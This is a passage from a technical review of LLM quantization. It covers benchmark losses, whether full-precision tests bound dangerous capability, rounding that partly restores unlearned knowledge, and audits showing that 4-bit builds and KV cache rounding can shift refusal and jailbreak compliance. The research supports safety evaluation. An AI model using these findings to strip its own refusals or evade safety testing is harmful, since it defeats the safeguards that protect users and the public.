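| Q4_K_M | 17 GB | 4.9 | little difference | no change | same as BF16 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | a bit lower | no change | noticeably lower |

Each average is the build's file size divided by the model's 27.78 billion weights, a count given in *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the model card of another build. The labels are only approximate, since the "2-bit" build uses about three bits per weight.

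Performance collapsed with the "1-bit" builds, the smallest of which is 6.2 GB, or about 1.8 bits per weight. At this size the model did no better on GPQA Diamond than random guessing (25%), and longer reasoning made the results worse. Migdał describes a nonlinear pattern, with no measurable change at first, then a small decline and finally a collapse. This makes it risky to extrapolate from a good 4-bit result to a smaller build.

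The matching Terminal-Bench scores are fairly weak evidence that the two builds are equally capable, because the benchmark has only 89 tasks. Suppose the 4-bit build and the original each passed seven tasks that the other failed. Their scores would be identical, but the standard error formula for paired answers gives a 90% interval of about ±7 points for the difference, so the test could easily miss a five-point loss. If the builds disagreed on the same share of tasks in a larger test, an evaluator would need more than 1,000 tasks to show that their scores were within two points of each other.

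Migdał ran GPQA Diamond and IFBench at low, medium and extra-high reasoning effort. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning effort changed the score drastically, while going from 16 bits to 4 made little difference. Anyone comparing two services therefore has to match reasoning effort before attributing a difference in scores to quantization.

Readers can't repeat most of these tests exactly because Unsloth replaced the 2-, 4- and 8-bit files on 19 August, a week before Migdał published the results. Unsloth's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.8*, claims that the new files are 10% more accurate at the same size. They may well be better, but someone who downloads the 4-bit build after reading the comparison gets weights that Migdał didn't test.

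### Claims by the makers of quantized builds

Companies that sell or publish quantized builds report that they perform about as well as the originals. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.8 27B build averaging 3.84 bits per weight kept 99.63% of the BF16 score. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ* reports that a 3-bit build scored 91.41% on GPQA Diamond, against 89.90% for the original. On the test's 198 questions, that is 181 right answers against 178. Both versions solved all 30 problems on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so that test could not show a gain. FriendliAI warns that the scores come from a single run and can vary a lot.

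The model card *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* describes a build with 2.47 bits per weight as "not measurably worse" than an FP8 version. It was one question behind on GPQA Diamond and slightly ahead on tests of common sense and programming. Migdał's 2-bit build did worse than the original on GPQA Diamond, even though its file is slightly larger than Escha-W2's. Escha-W2 may use a better quantization method, but the model card's three tests don't include long agent tasks, where Migdał found the clearest loss at 2 bits.

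Even the collapse at 1 bit may depend on the method. *Bonsai 27B gguf* describes a 3.9 GB build of the earlier Qwen3.6 27B with 1.125 bits per weight. Its makers report an average of 76.11 on 15 benchmarks, or 89.5% of the 16-bit score, which implies that the original averaged about 85. If these are percentages of correct answers, the share of wrong answers rose from about 15% to 24%, so a build that retains 89.5% of the original score also makes about 60% more mistakes. The build is clearly not equivalent to the original, but it scores far above chance even though it is smaller than the Unsloth builds that collapsed.

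### Losses that an average can hide

Lee and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-1B scored 33.36% at 16 bits and 34.04% in FP8, but its 4-bit versions scored only 17.97% with AWQ and 8.04% with GPTQ. The 405B model scored 94.84% both before and after AWQ quantization. A claim that 4-bit quantization preserves a model's capabilities should therefore specify the model's size.

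The 405B model was less robust on other tests. Its 4-bit AWQ build averaged 82.20 on six older benchmarks, slightly above the original's 81.89. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, the score fell from 76.18 to 47.52. Someone who ran only the older benchmarks would have missed this drop.

More bits don't guarantee a better result. An 8-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-70B scored 66.66 on IFEval, while a 4-bit build made with the same tool scored 72.71 and the original model scored 75.48. Lost precision alone can't explain this order. The cause may be a fault in the conversion or the evaluation, and a conversion fault would also affect anyone who uses the build. Lee and colleagues also found that performance didn't always drop most on the hardest tasks, and concluded that quantization magnifies weaknesses a model already has.

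Less-resourced languages may be one such weakness. GPQA Diamond, IFBench, GSM8K and IFEval are all in English. Rounding mostly changes answers that were nearly tied, and near-ties are probably more common in a language the model has seen little of. Leaving such languages out of the calibration text could add to the problem. FriendliAI says it included multilingual text in the calibration data for its 3-bit build, but both of its benchmarks are in English. A company that serves a quantized model in Yoruba or Khmer would need to test it in that language.

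### Long reasoning and agent tasks

Each token a reasoning model writes depends on the ones before it, so one altered token can change the rest of its reasoning. The model may correct a resulting mistake and still reach the right answer, but it takes longer, which accuracy doesn't measure. Migdał's 2-bit build took about as many turns as the original on Terminal-Bench tasks that both solved, but wrote roughly a quarter more tokens. FriendliAI's figures show no such pattern at 3 bits, with 2% more tokens on AIME and slightly fewer on GPQA Diamond.

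Quantization can also make answers more expensive in commercial services. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the blogger collectgarbage tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in FP8. The test compared Z.AI's FP8 service with two third-party FP4 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several providers offer the same model. The FP4 services used 6% more tokens per problem, and some answers ran until they hit the token limit, so the user paid the maximum and got no usable answer. One FP4 service had the same list price as Z.AI's but cost 40% more per answer.

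Providers also differ in software and settings, so FP4 may not be responsible for all of this. But collectgarbage also tested some of the same providers on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had trained for 4-bit weights, and found much more consistent performance. This makes it less likely that carelessness alone explains the differences, and it fits the purpose of quantization-aware training, which is to preserve performance at lower precision. The hosting company Together AI makes a similar point about DeepSeek-V4, and considers the loss from a well-made 4-bit version barely noticeable, depending on the task.

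Umans AI's *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* is harsher, calling a 4-bit build of GLM-5.2 "fast, cheap, and not worth serving". This is one provider's judgement of one build, but it went against the provider's financial interest. GLM-5.2 was the busiest model Umans AI served, and the company estimated that NVFP4 would shrink the weights from about 744 GB to 420 GB and raise potential throughput by roughly 1.8 times.

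SparkEngineAI's *OpenClaw Quantization Research* covers a wider range of agent tasks. It compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of models with 9 to 744 billion weights. Models under 30 billion weights lost 3–5% of their score, while those above 200 billion lost less than 2% and in some cases gained up to 1.4%. Losses varied much more by type of task:

| Agent task | Share of the BF16 score lost under NVFP4 |
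|---|---|
| Coding | 12.3% |
| Compliance | 8.7% |
| Terminal | 6.7% |
| Workflow | 6.2% |
| Operations | 2.7% |
| Security | 2.4% |

These are relative losses, so a coding score of 60 would fall to about 53. The terminal result and the unchanged Terminal-Bench score of Migdał's 4-bit build can both be true. If the original passes 70% of tasks, a relative loss of 6.7% is 4.7 points, which is probably too small to detect in a test with 89 tasks. The formats also differ, since Q4_K_M rounds only the weights, while NVFP4 builds often round activations as well.

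### Does a full-precision test give an upper bound on dangerous capability?

Developers test whether their models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They could skip repeating these tests on every quantized build if the full-precision model's result were an upper bound. The argument that it is one is that rounding adds no knowledge, so a quantized build shouldn't be able to complete a dangerous task that the full-precision model can't.

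The benchmark results mostly support this. Quantized builds sometimes score higher than their originals, but usually by an amount that could be due to chance. For example, the 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.13 points on GSM8K in tests by Lee and colleagues. Their results on the older benchmarks include nearly 200 comparisons between a quantized build and its original, so a few gains of this size are unsurprising. An evaluator whose reference build scores just below a danger threshold should still leave some margin for noise.

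The bound is weaker for individual questions, because a quantized build gets some right that the original got wrong. Suppose the reference build gives a correct but dangerous answer a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the reference build fails, but a tiny rounding error can make the quantized build succeed. An evaluator can avoid this by sampling several answers and counting the best one. Over ten samples, the reference build would produce the dangerous answer at least once with a probability of 99.9%. The first test missed knowledge the reference build already had, and quantization added none.

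Evaluators should therefore test the reference build as hard as a determined user would. Migdał's results show that a 4-bit build at extra-high reasoning effort can easily outperform a BF16 build at low effort, so a low-effort test gives no upper bound on what users can get. If the reference build refuses a request, evaluators may also learn little about whether it could have helped, and a quantized build may not refuse the same requests. Developers can get around this by testing a version trained not to refuse.

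The argument also depends on quantization only rounding the model's weights. Quantization-aware training can add abilities as well as preserve them, so a developer who uses it should test the result as a new model. When the official release is a 4-bit build, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, testing that release already includes the effects of rounding.

For useful abilities, users need to know how badly a quantized model might perform, but the full-precision score is roughly an upper bound. A hospital that relies on a model to follow strict instructions, for example, needs to know the worst performance to expect from the variant it is served. The 405B build lost 29 points on IFEval, and even a loss that large is consistent with the upper bound.

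### Unlearning and rounding

The clearest exception to the upper bound involves unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as copyrighted text or instructions for making a pathogen. Researchers have found that quantization can partly restore what unlearning removed, so that the 4-bit copy correctly answers some questions about the topic that the full-precision model gets wrong.

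This happens because unlearning methods usually change the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. In the earlier rounding example, the four-weight group had a step of about 0.071, and every weight between 0.321 and 0.393 rounds to 0.357. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.33 to 0.35, the 4-bit build would store 0.357 either way. At 8 bits the steps would be about 18 times finer, and most of the change would survive. Even at 4 bits, weights that moved across a rounding boundary keep some of the change or exaggerate it, so the knowledge may return only in part.

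Rounding adds no knowledge here either. Unlearning changed the weights only slightly, and rounding moved them back towards their original values. A developer can restore the upper bound by testing the model from before unlearning, which gives a cautious estimate for both the unlearned model and its quantized version. But to claim that unlearning made the model safe, the developer also has to test the 4-bit builds that people will use.

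### Cheaper access

A quantized model can increase risk even if it is slightly less capable, because more people can run it. The memory needed for the weights is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to get bytes. For the BF16 version of Qwen3.8 27B this gives

$$27.78 \text{ billion} \times \frac{16}{8} = 55.6 \text{ GB.}$$

At 4.9 bits per weight, the 4-bit build's weights take up 17 GB. The KV cache adds 2.3 GB for every 32,000 tokens at 16 bits, according to Migdał. With 64,000 tokens of context, the build needs about 21.6 GB and fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card such as the RTX 4090. The BF16 weights alone are more than twice the size of that card's memory.

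The larger Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion weights, and Unsloth lists it at 4.9 TB in BF16 and 657 GB in a 2-bit build. With 80 GB per data-centre GPU, the BF16 version needs 62 GPUs and the 2-bit build needs nine, excluding memory for the KV cache. These figures don't show whether the 2-bit build keeps most of the model's abilities.

When computer memory is limited, quantizing a larger model can also provide more capability than running a smaller one at full precision. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B took up 6 GB at 16 bits and averaged 61.45 on the older benchmarks. A 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B took up 4 GB and averaged 67.42, which was 1.81 points lower than the 8B model scored before quantization. Testing the 8B model at full precision gives a valid upper bound on what the 4-bit build can do, but doesn't measure how many more people can use that capability once the model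 is quantized.

Speed matters too, especially for tasks where a user can check whether an attempt worked. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and a faster 4-bit build succeeds on 9%. At the 1.8-fold throughput that Umans AI estimated, a budget that covers ten attempts with the original would cover 18 with the 4-bit build. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 65% to 82%. The original's success rate per attempt is therefore an upper bound for the 4-bit build, even though the 4-bit build is more likely to succeed within the same budget. Extra tokens and runaway answers would reduce this advantage.

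Memory is only one obstacle to running a model at home. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports that a 32 GB card running llama.cpp took about 30 minutes to produce its first token at very long contexts. The testers suspected a software fault and tried a different program. People who can't buy the hardware can also rent it. Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented GPUs for all the benchmarks, including those of the BF16 version. Quantization therefore matters most to people who want to run a model cheaply, for a long time, or on their own machine, where no provider can monitor their requests.

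People who need a quantized build often lack the memory to compare it with the original. The model card for *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* gives only absolute scores. The build's maker left the comparison with the 55.6 GB BF16 original to someone with more memory, partly because the two models would not fit together on a 32 GB card.

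## Does a quantized model refuse the same requests?

A quantized model doesn't always refuse the same requests as the original. In most tests, 8-bit builds refuse about as often as the original. A 4-bit build may refuse more, less or equally often, and researchers can't yet predict which. The upper-bound argument for capabilities doesn't apply to refusals, because a model that refuses a request could often have answered it, so a small disturbance can turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

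During post-training, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. According to earlier research that Kaya cites, refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single direction in the model's activations, roughly a pattern that is stronger when the model is about to refuse. A rounding error that changes one early token can therefore turn a refusal into an answer.

To measure refusal, evaluators send a model harmful requests and usually have another model, the judge, label the replies. The share of requests the model complies with is its compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. A careful test also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

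### Early comparisons with pruning

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) applied five compression methods to three language models and tested eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. The 4-bit models stayed about as trustworthy as the originals, whereas pruning half the weights substantially reduced trustworthiness. Moderate quantization improved some scores for ethics and fairness, but trustworthiness fell at 3 bits.

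The four-weight rounding example shows why pruning damages a model so much more than quantization does. Setting the two smallest weights, 0.12 and 0.07, to zero produces about 15 times the squared error of 4-bit rounding. Pruning also saves less memory. The remaining half of the weights still take 16 bits each, so the file averages 8 bits per original weight, plus the space needed to record which weights were removed. A typical 4-bit build averages 4.5 bits per weight. Better pruning methods adjust the remaining weights to compensate, but they start from a larger error.

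These results made 4-bit quantization look fairly safe, but other early studies were less consistent. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. One found that quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals) better than the originals. Another found no clear link between quantization and robustness to adversarial inputs.

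### Audits of several models and methods

Kharinaev and colleagues then ran their own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, which had undergone safety training, and Mistral 7B v0.2, which they describe as unaligned. Besides AWQ, they used a method called QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unquantized, and two forms of vector quantization, QUIP# and AQLM, which encode groups of weights together instead of rounding each one separately. For the hardest test they collected 1,067 questions that GPT-4o expected a model to refuse. A judge model found these shares of safe answers:

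| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. This is unlikely to be chance, because Mistral lost 8.4 points with QUIK, and with 1,067 questions the 90% interval for the difference between two builds is about ±2 to ±3 points. AWQ's 1.7-point loss on Mistral could easily be noise. Two of the 2-bit results are also better than some 4-bit results for the same model, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how safe a quantized model is.

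Five linguists also labelled the answers of four versions of Llama. For the 2-bit QUIP# build, the share of safe answers fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe answers accounted for about half of the drop, rising from 7.4% to 13.5%. Most of the rest was gibberish or repeated text, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. Counting every answer that wasn't clearly safe as harmful would therefore have overstated the danger.

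One of the four versions was a copy of Llama whose weights someone had edited to remove its refusals. The linguists judged only 58.7% of its answers safe. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, the edited copy averaged 73.9%, the same as the original. Picking the safest option is evidently different from refusing a dangerous request. Several of the earlier studies used only multiple-choice questions, so their reassuring results are weak evidence about refusal.

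*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, June 2026), a larger audit, was more reassuring about ordinary quantization. It tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures between 0 and 1. (A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely tokens more often.) Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 for each of the 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

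Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training. However, all their 8-bit builds used GPTQ and all their 4-bit builds used AWQ, so their results can't separate the effect of bit width from that of the quantization method. The results also don't show whether a different 4-bit build of the same seven models would have done as well, and the QUIK results for Llama and Mistral give some reason to doubt that it would.

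Other audits report large drops in refusal. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on medical requests fell by 17.8% at 4 bits, the largest drop among the models it tested. According to Kaya's summary, Kadadekar found changes of up to 57 points in some builds, but none above 3 points in the Q4_K_M builds.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

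Kaya suspected that audits disagree either because their models react differently to any disturbance or because each build contains a different rounding error. To test this, Kaya compared the BF16 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with several quantized builds on identical prompts, and fixed the main tests before collecting the data. The software always chose the most likely token. For the two models Kaya checked, generating 100 replies twice from the same BF16 weights gave identical text, so the software added no noise.

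The study used two settings. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 harmful requests, and the test software inserted the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for the model to continue. This setting tests how easily someone can bypass the model's refusals. In the "free start", the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

The 8-bit builds provided a baseline. In the forced start, the judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. But the changes in each direction nearly balanced, and the net shifts were only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all consistent with zero. At 4 bits the changed-answer share roughly doubled, and two of the net shifts were significant (positive numbers mean more compliance):

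| Setting, 4-bit builds | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |
| Free start | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |

With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0% of the requests to 24.2%, a shift with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 9.8 points. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build had written which, and found a much larger shift of 19.4 points.

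The gap comes largely from replies that the software cut off after 128 tokens. Many began with something like a refusal, then started to comply just before the cut. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, whereas Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Their labels differed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones.

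The 19.4-point rise is very uncertain, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge had found no harm in either reply for 393 of the prompts, and Kaya checked only 25 of those pairs, so each checked pair represents about 16 prompts. Changing one label in that group moves the estimate by 2.8 points. The direction is more certain than the size, because a second judge model also found a rise, of 11.0 points.

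Llama-3.2-3B's compliance instead fell in the free start, from 45.0% to 34.8% (the interval for the change was −14.0 to −6.2 percentage points). Kaya had first noticed this drop on 200 other prompts, then predicted its direction for the 400 new ones. The drop disappeared when the test software supplied a generic compliant opening for the same prompts, so it seems to depend on the model generating its own first words.

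The 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it had not become better at recognizing harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), though this comparison was exploratory. Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests barely changed. A developer who looked only at the harmful prompts would have called this build safer and missed that some legitimate users would find it less helpful.

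### Separating the rounding from its size

To separate the effects of the size and pattern of the weight changes in a 4-bit build, Kaya computed the build's rounding error $E$ and made full-precision models by changing the original weights $W$. For three models, Kaya shuffled the error within each group of 64 weights before adding it. Three others used random Gaussian noise of the same size. For another, called the mirror, Kaya subtracted the error, giving $W - E$. Kaya also made models with half or twice the error added.

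If any disturbance of that size made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, the shuffled and random builds should have done so too. On average they hardly moved either model. The table shows the shifts in the two settings where the 4-bit build had a significant effect:

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
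| Mirror, $W - E$ | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling it changed compliance almost in proportion. A simple calculation explains why. Let $m_i$ be the model's margin on prompt $i$, meaning how strongly it favours refusing over complying. For a small error, the margin changes by about

$$\Delta m_i \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial W_j}\, E_j,$$

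which multiplies each weight's error by the margin's sensitivity to that weight and adds up the results. Changing the sign of every error changes the sign of the sum, and halving the errors halves it. If many prompts depend on the same weights in a similar way, their margins all move together, and the compliance rate shifts. With random errors the sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average over many random builds should be near zero even if each build has a shift of its own.

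The random builds varied, especially for Llama-3.2-3B, where their shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Their standard deviation was 5.0 points, and the real build was 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation was 2.1 points, and the real build was 2.8 standard deviations from the average. Six random builds are therefore too few to show that real rounding is unusually harmful or protective compared with random errors of the same size. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the direction of the shift depends on the particular error in the build.

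Comparing the real build with the mirror separates Llama's shift into two parts. The part that reverses with the error's sign is −7.0 points (half the difference between their shifts), and the part that stays the same is −3.3 points (half the sum). Up to a third of the shift may therefore come from a general tendency of Llama-3.2-3B to refuse more when its weights are disturbed, although the interval for this part extends to zero.

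Applying half of the rounding error made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant. This build still predicted the original model's harmless replies almost as well as the original did, with a loss of 0.005 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.038 under the full error. Halving the error therefore reduced the predictive loss more than sevenfold but reduced the behavioural shift by less than half. This is consistent with Felicio's square-root relation between divergence and changed tokens, since small errors affect the choice of tokens sooner than they affect the average fit.

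Real quantization methods gave equally varied results at similar sizes. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift in compliance (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. MXFP4 had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start (−0.7) but lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points in the free start. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. Its higher number of bits per weight doesn't explain this for Qwen2.5-3B, because an ordinary 4-bit build with the same 5.00 bits per weight still raised compliance by 4.1 points.

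The models' activations only partly explained the changes in refusal. In both models, the 4-bit error moved activations along the refusal direction as expected, towards compliance in Qwen2.5-3B and towards refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. But activations moved almost as far in some builds whose behaviour stayed the same. *Silent Alarm* (2026) measured how well a model's internal signals separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones, and found almost no change at 8 bits and uneven changes at 4 bits. Quantization sometimes improved this separation in models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, probably because rounding erased part of the edit, as it can with unlearning.

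Kaya tested three small models, and larger ones may be more stable. The study took one reply per prompt, without the random sampling that most chat services use. Its main judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as one of the models under test, and Kaya was the only human annotator. Kaya also did not test models trained for low precision, such as gpt-oss.

### Why audits disagree

Two audits of the same model at 4 bits can reach opposite conclusions, partly because rounding error differs between builds. If one audit tests the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-3B and the other tests a Q4_K_M build, one may find an increase in compliance and the other none, and both can be right. The results also depend on the prompts each audit uses.

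Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, from August 2026. As Kaya summarizes it, they found that quantization shrinks a model's decision margins instead of adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula for the margin after quantization:

$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

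where $c$ is usually below one. According to the same account, this predicts how often decisions change across the sixteen models.

Shrinking alone can't change the most likely choice, because multiplying a margin by 0.8 doesn't change its sign, but adding the offset $b$ can. With $c = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$, a refusal with a margin of 2 still has a margin of 1.3, but one with a margin of 0.3 drops to −0.06 and becomes compliance. Every refusal with a margin below 0.375 would become compliance. With $b = +0.3$, the model would instead start refusing some requests that it used to answer.

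When software samples tokens at random, shrinking the margin changes how often the model complies, even without an offset. Suppose the margin is the log-odds of refusal. A prompt with a 10% chance of compliance then has a margin of about 2.2, and shrinking it by a fifth raises that chance to 14.7%. The same proportional shrinkage lowers a 90% chance of compliance to 85.3%. The same build could therefore look more dangerous on requests that the model usually refuses and safer on those it usually answers.

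Other studies describe quantization as noise. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), the chance that a decision changes depends on the size of the margin relative to the noise scale $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{change} \mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision has a 16% chance of changing if its margin equals the noise scale, and a 2% chance if its margin is twice as large. This worked fairly well for reward models, which score answers during training. In 30 combinations of model and method, at least 88.9% of the changes occurred within two units of noise. But for Qwen2.5-3B acting as a judge, the formula predicted changes in 23.6% of decisions at 4 bits, and the actual figure was 37.6%.

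Neither account holds in every case. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested a small model that chooses among fixed options and found a downward shift with growing noise, not shrinkage towards zero. The studies do agree that borderline decisions are the most likely to change, as Dutta and colleagues found for exam questions. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why biased answers became more common in its tests but refusals stayed intact, since the models had refused by a wide margin.

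The choice of test set can therefore largely determine the result. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, only 4% of the items resembling the model's training data had a margin below one, compared with 59% of the items from public test sets. This gap accounted for much of the difference in how many decisions changed. Chat models often refuse plain harmful requests by a wide margin too. Without a forced opening, the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B complied with only 1.6% of Kaya's requests, so its compliance could rise much more than it could fall. At 4 bits, it reached 4.3%. With jailbreak prompts that succeed about half the time, compliance can rise or fall substantially.

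Sampling is another source of disagreement. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated 876 harmful prompts with different random seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with inconsistent outcomes rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1 in vulnerable models, even when average attack success changed only modestly. Auditors who sample one reply per prompt may mistake this variation for an effect of quantization on individual prompts.

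The measured effect also depends on which prompts researchers test and whether they average across models. Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often on Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new ones, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Testing only the first set would have suggested a substantial loss of safety. The average forced-start shift across all three models was only about +1.5 points and not significant, which hid a clear problem in one of them.

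### Restoring refusal

A developer who finds that a 4-bit build refuses too few requests can try to repair it. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a "safety patch", which is further safety training for the quantized model that uses the original model's behaviour as a guide and changes mainly the weights that matter most for safety. The paper reports that the patched models regained about the same level of safety as their originals, with little loss of usefulness.

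*Q-resafe* also tested unusually varied conditions, including one test that generated 49 replies to each request under different sampling settings. This can uncover failures that a single reply would miss. In one example, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 made Llama-2-7B comply with a request it had refused. If a build has a 1% chance of complying under each setting and the settings are independent, the chance of at least one compliant reply in 49 is 39%. Passing under many settings is therefore stronger evidence that a repair works than passing only at temperature 0.

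Preventing the damage may be simpler than repairing it. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) describes a way to identify the weights most important for safety and fairness and preserve them during quantization. The paper reports that this reduces the loss of both without retraining. It needn't take much more memory, since keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits would raise the average from 4.5 to about 4.6 bits per weight, plus some space to record their positions. The paper also reports that, without protection, safety losses were especially large in languages other than English, so a repair tested only in English might not help the users who need it most.

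Which weights are protected matters a great deal. QUIK keeps its most influential weights unquantized, which may explain its good result on Llama, but Mistral still lost 8.4 points. Kaya tried a recipe that keeps some layers at 6 bits, and Qwen2.5-3B's compliance still rose by 8.0 points. Neither recipe selects weights for their effect on refusal, so these failures aren't evidence against a method that looks for safety-critical weights directly.

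Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes repairing a quantized model by projecting its weights back into a "safety-aligned subspace", a set of weight combinations associated with safe behaviour. The projected weights will generally no longer match the values that a 4-bit format can store, so anyone who wants to keep the model at 4 bits may have to round them again. This introduces a new error that could also affect refusal.

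A repaired model is a new build, whichever repair method was used, because its weights differ from those of both the original and the faulty quantized version. Test results from those two versions therefore don't automatically apply to it. Evaluators need to test its responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a repair can reduce harmful answers simply by making the model refuse more. They also need to repeat capability tests, particularly if the repair involved further training.

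Even a successful repair covers only the weights, and rounding the KV cache can also remove refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou showed this in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, which tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by up to four bits between model families, so no single cache setting was safe for all of them. A hosting company can therefore leave a repaired model's weights unchanged and still serve a variant that refuses less often.

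## Can a quality check or a standard safety test replace a new evaluation?

At 4 bits or below, developers cannot reliably replace a new evaluation with evidence of unchanged text quality, a passed refusal test or reassuring results for other models. They have good reason to want a substitute, because one model can have dozens of quantized builds, each of which can run with several cache settings. A shorter test is easier to justify at 8 bits, where most studies find little change.

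### Text quality and refusal

A team that quantizes a model usually checks first whether it still writes good answers. In June 2026, Kadadekar tested whether this check could also replace a safety test. The study covered six models from four families, each with about 1 to 7 billion weights. It tested six baselines and 45 quantized builds, which used either GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2 or 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ.

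Each build answered 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. Two of the quality scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, compare an answer with a reference text, by meaning and by shared word sequences. The safety prompts covered refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points:

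| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
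| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

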